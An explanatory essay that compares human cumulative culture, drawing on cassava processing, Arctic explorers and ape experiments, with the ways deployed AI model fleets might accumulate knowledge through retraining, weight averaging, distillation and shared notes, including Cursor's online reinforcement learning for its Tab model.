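# Cumulative Culture as a Model for How AI Fleets Learn

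## What cumulative culture and AI fleets are, and how they came to be compared

Cumulative culture is socially transmitted knowledge that improves over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent alone. Many anthropologists and evolutionary biologists think it explains why humans came to dominate the planet. They argue that even clever people struggle to survive when stranded in an unfamiliar place, because survival normally depends on methods that earlier people worked out and passed on.

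An AI fleet is all the deployed copies of a model whose experience the developer can collect. A large developer runs many copies at once, and each works through tasks and runs into problems. If the developer trains the next version on the best of that experience, the population of copies may improve from version to version even though no single copy learned anything lasting. This resembles the way human populations accumulated knowledge. The closeness of the resemblance matters for forecasting, because if fleets accumulate knowledge the same way, a test of what one copy can do today is a poor guide to what the fleet will be able to do later.

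### Cumulative culture in humans

Individual learning is learning from one's own trial, error and reasoning. Social learning is learning from other individuals or from what they have made. A girl who copies her aunt's knot learns socially, and so does a girl who unpicks her aunt's net to see how the knot is tied. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine culture* (2023), also count learning from other people's products as social learning. This matters for AI because language models get most of what they know from text and code that people have produced.

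Many animals learn from one another. In 1993, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" for a feature of human culture that animal culture seems to lack. *Cumulative Culture*, an encyclopedia entry by Derex (2026), describes it as a process in which innovations accumulate across individuals and generations until they produce something no single person could have invented.

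Bitter cassava, a root crop that contains cyanide, is a good example. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard and a leading advocate of the cultural account, explained the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025). The untreated root tastes unpleasant. Rinsing makes it taste good enough to eat, but a person who lives on rinsed cassava still accumulates cyanide over the years. Populations in South America developed a long procedure that removes the danger altogether, without knowing any chemistry. Henrich argues that people take the obvious first steps because of the taste, and that some households then happen to process the root more thoroughly than others. Those households stay healthier and raise more children. Neighbours notice that a family is thriving and copy many of the things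 it does, including its recipes.

That is a reconstruction, since nobody recorded the generations in which it would have happened. Firmer evidence comes from Africa, where people began eating the plant improperly processed after it was introduced, and suffered goitre and cyanide poisoning. They had not been given the recipe along with the crop, and capable adults could not work it out from the root alone.

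Improvement of this sort depends on a ratchet, which means that each improvement is kept, so later learners start from it instead of having to rediscover it. Suppose a mother knows five steps for treating cassava. Her daughter learns all five in childhood, and if the daughter happens to find a useful sixth, her own children learn all six. The name comes from the mechanical device that turns in only one direction.

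But human populations do lose useful knowledge, which Derex calls "cultural loss". This can happen when a population becomes too small or isolated, or when learners lose contact with the people who have the knowledge. The usual example is Tasmania, where researchers think demographic changes led people to lose complex tools they had once made. Faithful copying protects against loss, but it preserves useless steps as well as useful ones, so improvement also needs some way of favouring better variants. In the cassava story, the neighbours do this by copying whoever is doing well, which researchers call payoff-biased learning.

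Copying successful individuals can work even when nobody understands what is being copied. Henrich described research by Jacob Harris, Kim Hill and Rob Boyd, who questioned Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows. The hunters had learned some of the mechanics through use, but they could say little about how a different wood would perform, because they had never tried one, and they did not know how much the compression of the wood matters. The tradition that produced their good bows contained more knowledge than any of its members could explain. Derex says it is still an open question how far cumulative culture also draws on individual reasoning about causes.

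Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna gave the name "collective brain" to a population whose connected members jointly produce and store knowledge. Both the size of the population and how well its members are connected matter. A larger population produces more variants, offers more people to learn from and is less likely to lose knowledge. Connections matter because an invention helps other people only if it reaches them.

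Derex acknowledges that the field lacks a clear and consistent definition of cumulative culture. The widely accepted test is whether improvements accumulate across generations. Some researchers have recently favored a stricter test, open-endedness, which is the capacity to keep producing new and increasingly diverse things. An AI fleet that got better with every version at the same narrow set of programming tasks would pass the first test but fail the second.

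### Weights, copies and frozen deployment

A language model is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, described the usual way of adjusting them in a December 2022 interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm. If a network is shown a picture of a cat and outputs "dog", the training algorithm works backwards through the network's connections to find how they should change so that the same picture yields "cat" next time. Training a modern model involves an enormous number of such corrections.

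A copy is one running instance of a model, and copies of the same version have identical weights. Because the weights are numbers in a file, a developer can load them onto a thousand machines and have a thousand copies with exactly the same knowledge. People's knowledge can't be copied this way. Hinton pointed out in the same interview that the connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another, because their meaning depends on the particular neurons around them.

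Developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights before release, so the copies customers use are frozen. A frozen copy still adapts within a session. If a user gives it a French phrase with its translation, then a second phrase, it will continue the pattern. If the user corrects a mistake, it will usually take the correction into account. Researchers call this in-context learning, which is a misleading name. The *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023) says people at the meeting repeatedly pointed out that the weights don't change. The text in front of the model changes what it produces next, and the adaptation is lost once that text is gone.

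Frozen copies lack continual learning, which is lasting learning by a model while it is in use. If a copy spends an afternoon tracing a software failure to an undocumented setting, a new session tomorrow starts without that discovery unless somebody saves a note for later sessions to read. A copy helping another customer at the same time does not have it either. A thousand copies may each solve the same problem from scratch, and adding more copies does not give the population a ratchet.

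### The five steps of fleet retraining

Developers can add one from outside through fleet retraining, which means training the next version of a model on selected experience from its deployed copies. The afternoon's discovery about the software setting can illustrate the five steps.

1. Deploy. The developer releases a version, and its copies go to work for many users on many different tasks. One copy runs into the failure and, after several wrong guesses, finds the setting.
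2. Collect. The developer gathers records of what the copies did, together with any sign of how it turned out: a program that passed its tests, say, or a user who complained. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a free research preview partly in order to get this kind of feedback. Records that customers or the law put out of the developer's reach drop out at this point, which is why a fleet can be smaller than the number of copies running.
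3. Select. Most records are routine, and many contain errors. People or automated graders decide which ones are worth learning from. If the session with the software failure ended in a working program, it may get through.
4. Train. The developer adjusts the weights, either by having the model imitate the selected records or by rewarding it for reaching similar outcomes on similar problems. The finding, or a more general habit of checking such settings, may now enter the weights. It may also fail to, since one record among millions can leave hardly any trace.
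5. Release. The new version replaces the old one. Whatever the training put into the weights, every new copy has from its first moment of use.

One round of these steps is a model generation. Successive generations may not overlap as human ones do, because the whole population can be replaced at once. Unlike neighbours in a village, the copies can also learn from each other without ever interacting, because one copy's experience reaches the others through the developer's records and training runs.

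Two other practices are easy to confuse with fleet retraining. The first is distillation, which transfers abilities from a teacher model to a student model by training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs. The teacher may never have been deployed to customers. The second is training successive models on model output without selecting which outputs to use. This risks model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

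Brinkmann and colleagues name three properties that any evolving culture must have: variation among traits, transmission between individuals, and selection of some traits over others. A fleet gets variation from the range of its tasks and the randomness in a model's output. The third step of the loop supplies selection, and the last two supply transmission. Having all three properties does not guarantee that anything accumulates, just as it did not in Tasmania.

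### How the comparison arose

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. The answer depended largely on whether AIs would share what they learned, which Yudkowsky thought would be hard. He argued that even two AIs running the same code would in effect think in different languages if each formed its own concept of an apple, though closely related agents built to trade knowledge might be an exception. Three days later, in a post called "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that new technologies begin in great variety and then converge on standards, and that groups that share standards slowly accumulate content and beat loners who start from scratch.

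That post is about software standards and does not mention culture, but Hanson made the link elsewhere. During the same debate he remarked that human innovations spread by imitation and communication, and in 2011 he wrote that the key human advantage was "accumulating insights via culture". Even then he had in mind many developers exchanging improvements in a market. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor in 2008, described something closer to a fleet. He observed that anyone employing software emulations of human brains would train one and copy it, since teaching each copy separately would be wasteful. Shulman's copies inherit the original's training, but his scenario includes no way for them to add their later experience to a common store.

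Hinton described the AI side of the comparison in a lecture in Cambridge in May 2023. According to his summary, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), identical digital copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Later that year, *Machine culture* brought together AI researchers and scholars of cultural evolution, including Henrich and Derex, though its main subject was how machines alter human culture. In *Social learning*, Mohtashami and Hartmann (2024) outlined a framework in which language models share knowledge in plain language, and compared it to how people learn from each other.

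Patel connected cumulative culture to AI fleets in the interview with Henrich, which Harvard University's *Joseph Henrich* (2025) page dates to 12 March 2025. He asked what to expect from AIs that can copy everything they know and multiply without limit, if a collective brain depends on the size of a population and how well it is connected. Patel meant future systems equal to humans, not the models available then. Henrich saw great potential for expanding the collective brain but had reservations about what perfect copying might remove.

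### Five questions for judging the comparison

The first question is how much of human success is due to culture. If individual intelligence explains most of it, we would learn little about AI even from a perfect match between fleets and human populations.

Experience can pass from one copy to another through averaged weight changes, selected transcripts or written notes. These methods transmit different information, lose different parts of it and require different resources, so an argument that holds for one may fail for the others.

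Evidence of a ratchet, in which knowledge builds up, must show that gains from the fleet's own experience survive into later generations and that further gains build on them. A new version that beats the old one is not enough, because the developer may also have used a bigger network or bought better data.

A fleet of a million AI instances may not find much that a fleet of a thousand would miss, because all the instances have the same weights. Human populations differ in this respect, since a larger one contains more people who differ from one another.

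Finally, the two cases differ in who selects what gets learned. In the cassava story, each household chose whom to copy, and its health depended on the choice. When a fleet is retrained, the developer chooses what the next generation learns from, either directly or through the graders it builds, and may select for something other than what is true or useful.

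## Decide how much of human success culture explains

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that individual intelligence is not enough to explain how humans spread across the planet. They accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and at reasoning about causes and other minds. Humans left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and lived in almost every land habitat outside Antarctica by 5,000 years ago. Local genetic change played only a small part. Clothing, shelter, tools and knowledge of animals let a tropical species live on the steppe and on sea ice, and Boyd and colleagues argue that no individual could have invented enough of these to survive in even one such place.

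The claim that culture explains human success can mean that accumulated knowledge is necessary, so that clever people fail without it, or that individual intelligence matters little once a population can accumulate knowledge. The evidence is good for the first reading and much weaker for the second. A forecast about AI depends heavily on which reading one accepts.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

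In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the heart of Netsilik Inuit territory. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived there for centuries.

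Getting that fat took many skills. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow and smell it to check that a seal still used it. He felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, covered most of the hole again and hung a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head on a line of braided sinew, so that the seal tired itself out instead of escaping. Making clothes warm enough to stand still in at −30 °C took still more skills.

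The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* gives an Australian parallel. In 1860, Robert Burke and three companions set off from a camp in central Australia for the north coast with six pack animals and twelve weeks of food. Getting there took eight weeks. They ate the animals on the way back, and only one of the four men survived, with the help of Aboriginal people.

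People chose these cases because they are striking, and the comparison between Franklin and Amundsen is complicated by the size of their parties. Franklin's 129 men had to find food in a place whose residents lived in small groups, while Amundsen had a crew of six. Even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed Franklin's party.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they were already used to living in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years afterward, the group had no kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fish, although the streams were full of char. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the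 Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew. So people can fail for two generations to reinvent a tool they need, even with some memory of what it looked like.

Intelligence still matters. Amundsen had to see that the Netsilik knew something he did not, and his crew had to master it. A chimpanzee could have lived with the same teachers for years without learning to sew a parka.

### Children and apes

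A comparison with apes can help show what kind of ability humans have more of. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose this age because schooling and writing had not yet influenced the children. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes on every task.

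| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks (space, quantity, causes) | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and much better on the social ones. When they had to use a stick to get something out of reach, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children.

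These results warrant caution. The score for copying rests on three trials with a human demonstrator. The children also did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds. And toddlers' scores are weak evidence of how far adult reasoning exceeds a chimpanzee's, or how much of that gap is due to culture.

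In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door open released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the last stage within two and a half hours. One of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53. The children told each other which button to push, copied each other's actions and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins never gave food away. Every child who reached the last stage had benefited from at least one of these kinds of help.

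Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity drive cumulative culture, but they had not tested whether a child could open the puzzle box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later ran that test in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, and some children reached the final stage without help. The puzzle box results are still evidence of a large difference between species in how they work together, but they cannot show that children produced something no individual could produce alone, as the definition of cumulative culture requires.

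### Practices that work without being understood

People often don't know why the techniques they use work, which is evidence against the view that reasoning produced human technology. Many fish that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy, and local taboos forbid those species to pregnant and breastfeeding women. Women in the same villages observe the same taboos but explain them quite differently, according to Boyd and colleagues, and they seem to learn the taboos from prestigious women. People in the Americas put chilli peppers in meat dishes, which probably protected them from infection, though nobody knew about microbes and everyone had to overcome an inborn dislike of the burning. People also follow the cassava recipe without knowing why it works.

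Children seem to be prepared for a world in which useful steps can look unnecessary. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps, children copy those steps too, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out and open the box more efficiently. Copying everything is a poor strategy for opening a simple box but a good one for preparing cassava, where a step that looks useless may be the one that removes the poison.

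In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a device can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by sliding the weights on its four spokes, according to CNRS, the French national research organisation. Weights near the axle let the wheel spin up more easily, and a high centre of mass gives it a better start.

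The experimenters arranged 70 French students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the possible maximum of about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was 4.6 out of ten for the first students and 4.5 for the last. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited such a theory concentrated on that factor and understood the other less well than students who inherited no theory.

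Critics doubt that the wheels improved without the students' reasoning. The students' choices were far from random, and from the start they tended to put the centre of mass in the sensible part of the wheel, as the experimenters noted. The problem also had only two dimensions, and each wheel came with an exact score, so a student could easily tell which of two inherited wheels to build on. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel. The safest reading is that, when feedback is good, a technology can improve faster than people's understanding of it.

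One invention by Inuit hunters in West Greenland combined reasoning, copying and luck. When guns arrived, the hunters could not use them from kayaks because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak. When that failed, he fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and kept coming loose, but younger hunters copied it. Their versions were even cruder, and they hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment. Underwater, the plate worked as a keel and held the kayak steady. Other hunters improved it over the next 50 years. Boyd and colleagues present this as a story of lucky error and copying, which it is, but Reimer had also diagnosed the problem correctly and borrowed a solution by analogy.

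### The case for reasoning

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker puts abilities like Reimer's at the centre of his account of human success. He starts from the fact that almost everything animals eat is part of some other organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Most predators can overcome a new defence only by evolving, but humans can think of a trap within an afternoon. His example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They smoke the animal in its burrow, seal the exits where smoke comes out and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, after several holes turned out to be empty, a man knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow so that the others could hear where to dig. Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge from earlier generations and improvised the rest.

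In Pinker's account, reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, and each made the other two more valuable. A good idea is worth more if its inventor can tell others about it. Teachers lose almost nothing by sharing know-how, since they keep it themselves. That makes it ideal to trade and gives people a reason to cooperate. Cooperation in turn makes it safe to talk. Pinker thinks this explanation is sufficient and sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what we ordinarily call history.

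Pinker predicts that the human genome will show many genes that natural selection favoured for their effects on intelligence, language or social life. Finding such genes would not settle the dispute, because the cultural account also expects selection for brains that learn well from others. The two sides disagree about where good designs come from. Pinker credits people who work out solutions and share the reasons, while Boyd and colleagues credit the slow sorting of variants that people only partly understand.

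Researchers who study cultural evolution have moved some way towards his view. In *Beyond social learning* (2021), Singh, Acerbi, Derex and colleagues argue that their field's attention to social learning has obscured the abilities that make it useful. One is foresight. In Langda, a village in New Guinea, boys start learning to make stone adzes at 12 or 13, and reaching the highest level of skill may take ten years, so someone who could think only about next week would never begin. Another is conversation, which lets learners ask about what they didn't understand. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) adds that people rarely learn purely from others or purely alone. An apprentice also experiments, within a structure that older people have set up. Even *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which sets out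 the cultural account, gives individual intelligence a key role. It describes many fairly weak minds outdoing any single genius by inventing and selecting over generations.

### Why cheap copying is not enough

Pinker and his allies think the benefit of social learning is obvious, because one person does the work of making a discovery and everyone else can learn it with little effort. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers built a simple model in which this benefit disappears, a result now known as Rogers' paradox.

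As a made-up example, suppose the right way of finding food is worth 10 points. A learner works it out alone and always succeeds, but has 4 points deducted for the effort, which leaves 6. A copier imitates a random member of the previous generation and has nothing deducted. In each generation, there is a one in four chance that the environment changes and makes the old method worthless.

| Copiers per 100 people | Copiers with the right method | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
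|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 75% | 7.5 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 68% | 6.8 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 60% | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 38% | 3.8 | 6 | 4.2 |

The first copier does well because everyone else is a learner and the method is out of date only a quarter of the time, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly imitate other copiers, and they may pass along a method that nobody has checked since the last change. With 50 copiers, all 50 learners and 30 of the copiers have the right method. A new copier therefore has an 80% chance of picking someone who was right and a 75% chance that the method still works, which gives a 60% chance of success, or 6 points on average. Copying now scores no better than learning, so it stops spreading. The population averages 6 points, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

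Boyd and colleagues use this result to argue against the claim that culture helps simply by spreading out the work of making discoveries. Copiers of this sort are free riders, and they multiply until free riding no longer gives them an advantage. Culture raises the average only if it helps the population produce better information.

People who copy selectively avoid the paradox. Suppose that half the time the environment gives a clear clue and working out the method uses only 1 point, while the rest of the time it uses 7. Someone who always works it out still uses 4 points on average and is left with 6. Someone who works it out when that is easy and copies when it is hard gets 9 points in the easy half. If everyone does this, copying again succeeds 60% of the time and yields 6 points in the hard half, so the average rises to 7.5. The population gains because people skip the hard discoveries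 and keep making the easy ones, which also keeps the stock of methods up to date.

Accumulation is another solution. A person who copies a decent bow starts close to a good design, and small changes have roughly an even chance of improving it. Large changes and designs from scratch nearly always produce a worse bow. Learners can also choose whom to copy. If a young man copies the shape of his bow from the best bowmaker in his village and the sinew work from the best hunter in the next one, he may make a better bow than either of theirs without inventing anything.

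### How fast the world changes

The same example shows why culture suits some environments and not others. If the chance of change in each generation is above 40%, even a lone copier among learners gets less than 6 points, so individual learning does better. If the environment hardly ever changes, natural selection has time to build the right behaviour into the genes, and no one needs to learn it. Culture does best in between. Henrich told Patel that change has to be slow enough for the parents' knowledge to be useful, but not so slow that genes might as well store it.

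Henrich uses this to explain why cumulative culture is rare. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal does better to use it for solving problems alone until others in its group know something worth learning. He thinks our ancestors got past this barrier two or three million years ago because the climate began to fluctuate more, they had hands that could use tools, and predators on the savanna may have pushed them into large groups, where somebody was more likely to be doing something useful.

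Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues built a computer model of how brains and culture evolve together, called the Cultural Brain Hypothesis. Simulated individuals are born, learn alone or from others, and may migrate to another group. Knowledge raises their odds of survival, while a larger brain by itself lowers them. Over many generations, larger brains become associated with larger groups, more knowledge and longer childhoods. Under some conditions, growth in knowledge and brain size becomes self-reinforcing. More knowledge in the group gives an advantage to individuals whose brains can absorb it, and those brains allow the group to hold still more. A species first needs to be moderately good at individual learning, since otherwise there is nothing to copy. Comparisons between living species only weakly support the associations found in the model.

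In the model, culture and intelligence drive each other, so they are hard to treat as rival explanations. Birch and Heyes, in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, suggest instead that genes supplied larger brains, better working memory and more self-control, while culture produced the special tools for learning from others, such as precise imitation and rules about whom to copy. If so, children learn how to learn from others, as they learn to read. They present this as a hypothesis worth testing, and much of their timeline, which begins more than 700,000 years ago, is conjecture.

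*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a modelling paper from July 2026, also finds an upper limit. Social learning takes hold only among agents of intermediate capacity, because agents with very little capacity behave too unreliably to be worth watching and highly capable ones hardly need to watch others. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are both very capable and very dependent on others. The paper's explanation starts from the fact that people keep changing their own environment.

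### Whether accumulation is what sets humans apart

Evidence from animals also complicates the cultural account. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two homing pigeons repeatedly flew home together. The experimenters then replaced one with an inexperienced bird, later replaced the more experienced bird of the new pair, and so on. The routes became more direct over the sequence of pairs, although no bird flew in all of them. Bighorn sheep that people had moved to unfamiliar land took decades to get good at following the spring growth uphill, and each generation was better at it than the last.

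In two experiments from 2024, animals learned from trained peers what untrained animals had not discovered on their own. Alice Bridges and colleagues trained some bumblebees to open a box in two steps, with no reward after the first. Untrained bees never opened it on their own, but a third of those that watched a trained bee learned to. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with 66 chimpanzees in two groups for three months, and none of them opened it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open it. However, humans devised the solution in both experiments, and neither experiment tested whether the animals would improve on it.

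Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman conclude from cases like these that accumulation can't be what sets human culture apart. In a 2025 article, they argue that human culture is unique in being open-ended. Pigeons can refine a route until it is nearly straight, and then there is nothing left to improve. People who have perfected the spear go on to invent the bow, and later the violin. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may require the ability to set new goals, recombine parts and reason by analogy, which includes much of what Pinker wanted to put first in explaining human success. Derex also thinks the animal cases remain controversial, since they lack the sustained growth in complexity seen in humans.

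Researchers have not settled how much of human success culture explains. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review from August 2026, lists the cultural account among several rival explanations of human evolution. Another is that hunters had to become better at technology and cooperation because their prey kept getting smaller.

### The version that applies to AI

The safe version of the claim is that a population can accumulate knowledge that no member could have produced alone, provided its members are capable enough to use what they inherit and something favours better variants over worse ones. The Polar Inuit case and the wheel experiment support this, and Pinker could accept it. The claim does not depend on brains or genes. It also means a fleet could acquire methods that work even though neither the copies nor the engineers can explain why.

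The claim that individual ability hardly matters should not be applied to AI. It rests largely on the fact that human genes changed little while human technology changed enormously, which makes culture the obvious explanation. AI developers can release a larger and better-trained network in the same version that absorbs the fleet's experience, and we can't tell from the human record which of the two will contribute more. If the 2026 modelling result holds for AI, more capable models may even gain less from one another's experience, because they can solve more problems alone.

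The ease of copying an AI model is weak evidence too. A fleet may avoid Rogers' trap, because a developer can decide how much its models explore, whereas copying in Rogers' model spreads because it benefits each copier. But in the worked example, even a planner who held copying at the ideal level would raise the average only from 6 to about 6.2, while selective copying raised it to 7.5. In a fleet, selective copying would mean that models investigate when an answer is easy to check and otherwise rely on what earlier versions learned.

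The limit on the rate of change also applies, with model generations in place of human ones. If a developer retrains every six months, a new version can usefully inherit a way of debugging programs, but not the news that a particular server was down in March.

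## Trace how one copy's experience reaches the others

Developers can release new versions of a model more often than every six months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release an update to one of its models every five hours. Other systems let copies leave notes for one another, which can help as soon as the next session. How experience passes from one copy to the others determines how fast a fleet learns and what it can learn.

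The copy in the earlier example spent an afternoon tracing a software failure to an undocumented setting. Its discovery could reach the other copies in four ways. The copy could adjust its own weights, and the developer could average its adjustments with those of other copies. The developer could train the next version on a record of the session. The developer could also use distillation, which means training another model to imitate one that already has this information. Or the copy could write the discovery down where others will read it.

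| Route | What travels | What gets lost | Delay | Main cost | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weight updates | A change to every weight | Most of what only one copy learned | Seconds, during training | Copies that can train, with fast links between them | None |
| Training on selected records | Session records and signs of how they turned out | Rare findings, and whatever the grading misses | Hours to months | Collecting, grading, training and testing | Copying whoever is doing well |
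| Distillation | A model's outputs | Anything the chosen prompts fail to bring out | One training run | Generating the outputs and training the student | Apprenticeship |
| Notes, skill files and code | Text or a program | Skills that are hard to put into words | Minutes | Reading the text again in every session | Recipes and tools |

### Averaging weight updates

In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed, Geoffrey Hinton described two copies of a network reading different parts of the internet. When one copy's training calls for a slightly stronger connection, say a weight of 2.5 instead of 2.4, the other copy receives that change too, and so benefits from text it never processed. The copies stay synchronized by averaging their weights, which number about a trillion in a large network.

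Hinton estimated that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits and that people in conversation share perhaps 10 bits a second. He estimated that copies share trillions of bits a second, and concluded that copies are billions of times better than people at sharing information. His abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture says millions of times, so the figures are best read as illustrations.

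Developers use the process Hinton describes to train large models before release. Many machines start with the same weights. Each calculates how the weights should change based on its own share of the data, and all of them apply the average change. If they do this after every small batch, the result is the same as if one network had worked through all the data. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

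Copies serving customers usually have frozen weights, however, so they have no changes to average. A small exception is a keyboard app that Google began testing in 2017. The app computes weight changes on each phone from what the phone's owner does, and sends only those changes to a server for averaging.

Averaging networks requires a common starting point. Suppose a tiny network has two internal units. Unit A responds to meowing and pushes towards the answer "cat", while unit B responds to barking and pushes towards "dog". A second network, trained separately, may work equally well with the two jobs swapped, because nothing in training fixes which unit does which. If a developer averages the two networks, each unit responds at half strength to both sounds and pushes equally towards both answers, so the averaged network can't tell a cat from a dog. Two copies of one network avoid this problem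 because unit A does the same job in both.

In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google averaged the weights of pairs of small networks trained to read handwritten digits. If two networks started with the same random weights and then trained on different examples, the averaged network did better than either of them, but if they started with different random weights, it did badly. Yudkowsky's 2008 worry that two AIs would each form their own concept of an apple therefore applies to models trained separately from the start, but much less to copies of one model.

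Copies that start out identical and then learn separately for months are a harder case. Dwarkesh Patel raises it in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He expects that developers will eventually update a model every day from millions of work sessions. He concedes that pooling many separately updated sets of weights may be technically harder than updating the weights for one user, but he thinks developers will solve that too.

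Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand learned about the software setting, a plain average keeps a thousandth of its change. The developer can scale up the changes, but this also amplifies the errors.

### What the trillion numbers contain

The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár replied to Hinton that bandwidth matters little if each interaction teaches the network little.

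A rough calculation supports him. A trillion weight changes at 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits. But the copy computed those changes from its starting weights, which all the other copies have, and the record of its session. A very long session of 100,000 words is about five million bits of plain text. Any other copy could compute the same changes from that text, so the changes contain no information about the world that isn't already in the text. Averaging is still useful because it saves the other copies from repeating the computation.

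Hinton's own comparison of brains and networks suggests the same. In a February 2026 conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, also transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds. A brain therefore has to learn as much as it can from each experience. A large language model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience than a person. Its training is good at packing that experience into few connections, which is different from learning a lot from one event.

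He also pointed out that a network gets much less information from reinforcement learning, in which it makes a guess and finds out only whether it was right, than from being shown the right answer. Much of the feedback that deployed copies get is of the first kind, such as whether a user accepts a suggestion or whether a program crashes.

A defender of Hinton can reply that a fleet learns little from each interaction but makes up for it with many interactions. This works for lessons that recur, because if 10,000 copies struggle with the same awkward piece of software, their weak signals add up. It helps much less with a discovery that one copy makes once, which is how human technology has often started. The plate that steadied Greenland kayaks began with one hunter, and others could copy it because they could see it.

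### Models that train on live use

The best-documented commercial case of fleet retraining is Cursor's. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes an early version. The Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion and a few other things.

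The training method works properly only on suggestions from the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond before the next update. One round took between an hour and a half and two hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers released a new model only every few months.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers used both models equally, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. Hundreds of millions of daily requests had mainly taught the model when to suggest nothing. This spares programmers distractions, but it is far from a fleet discovering new ways to program.

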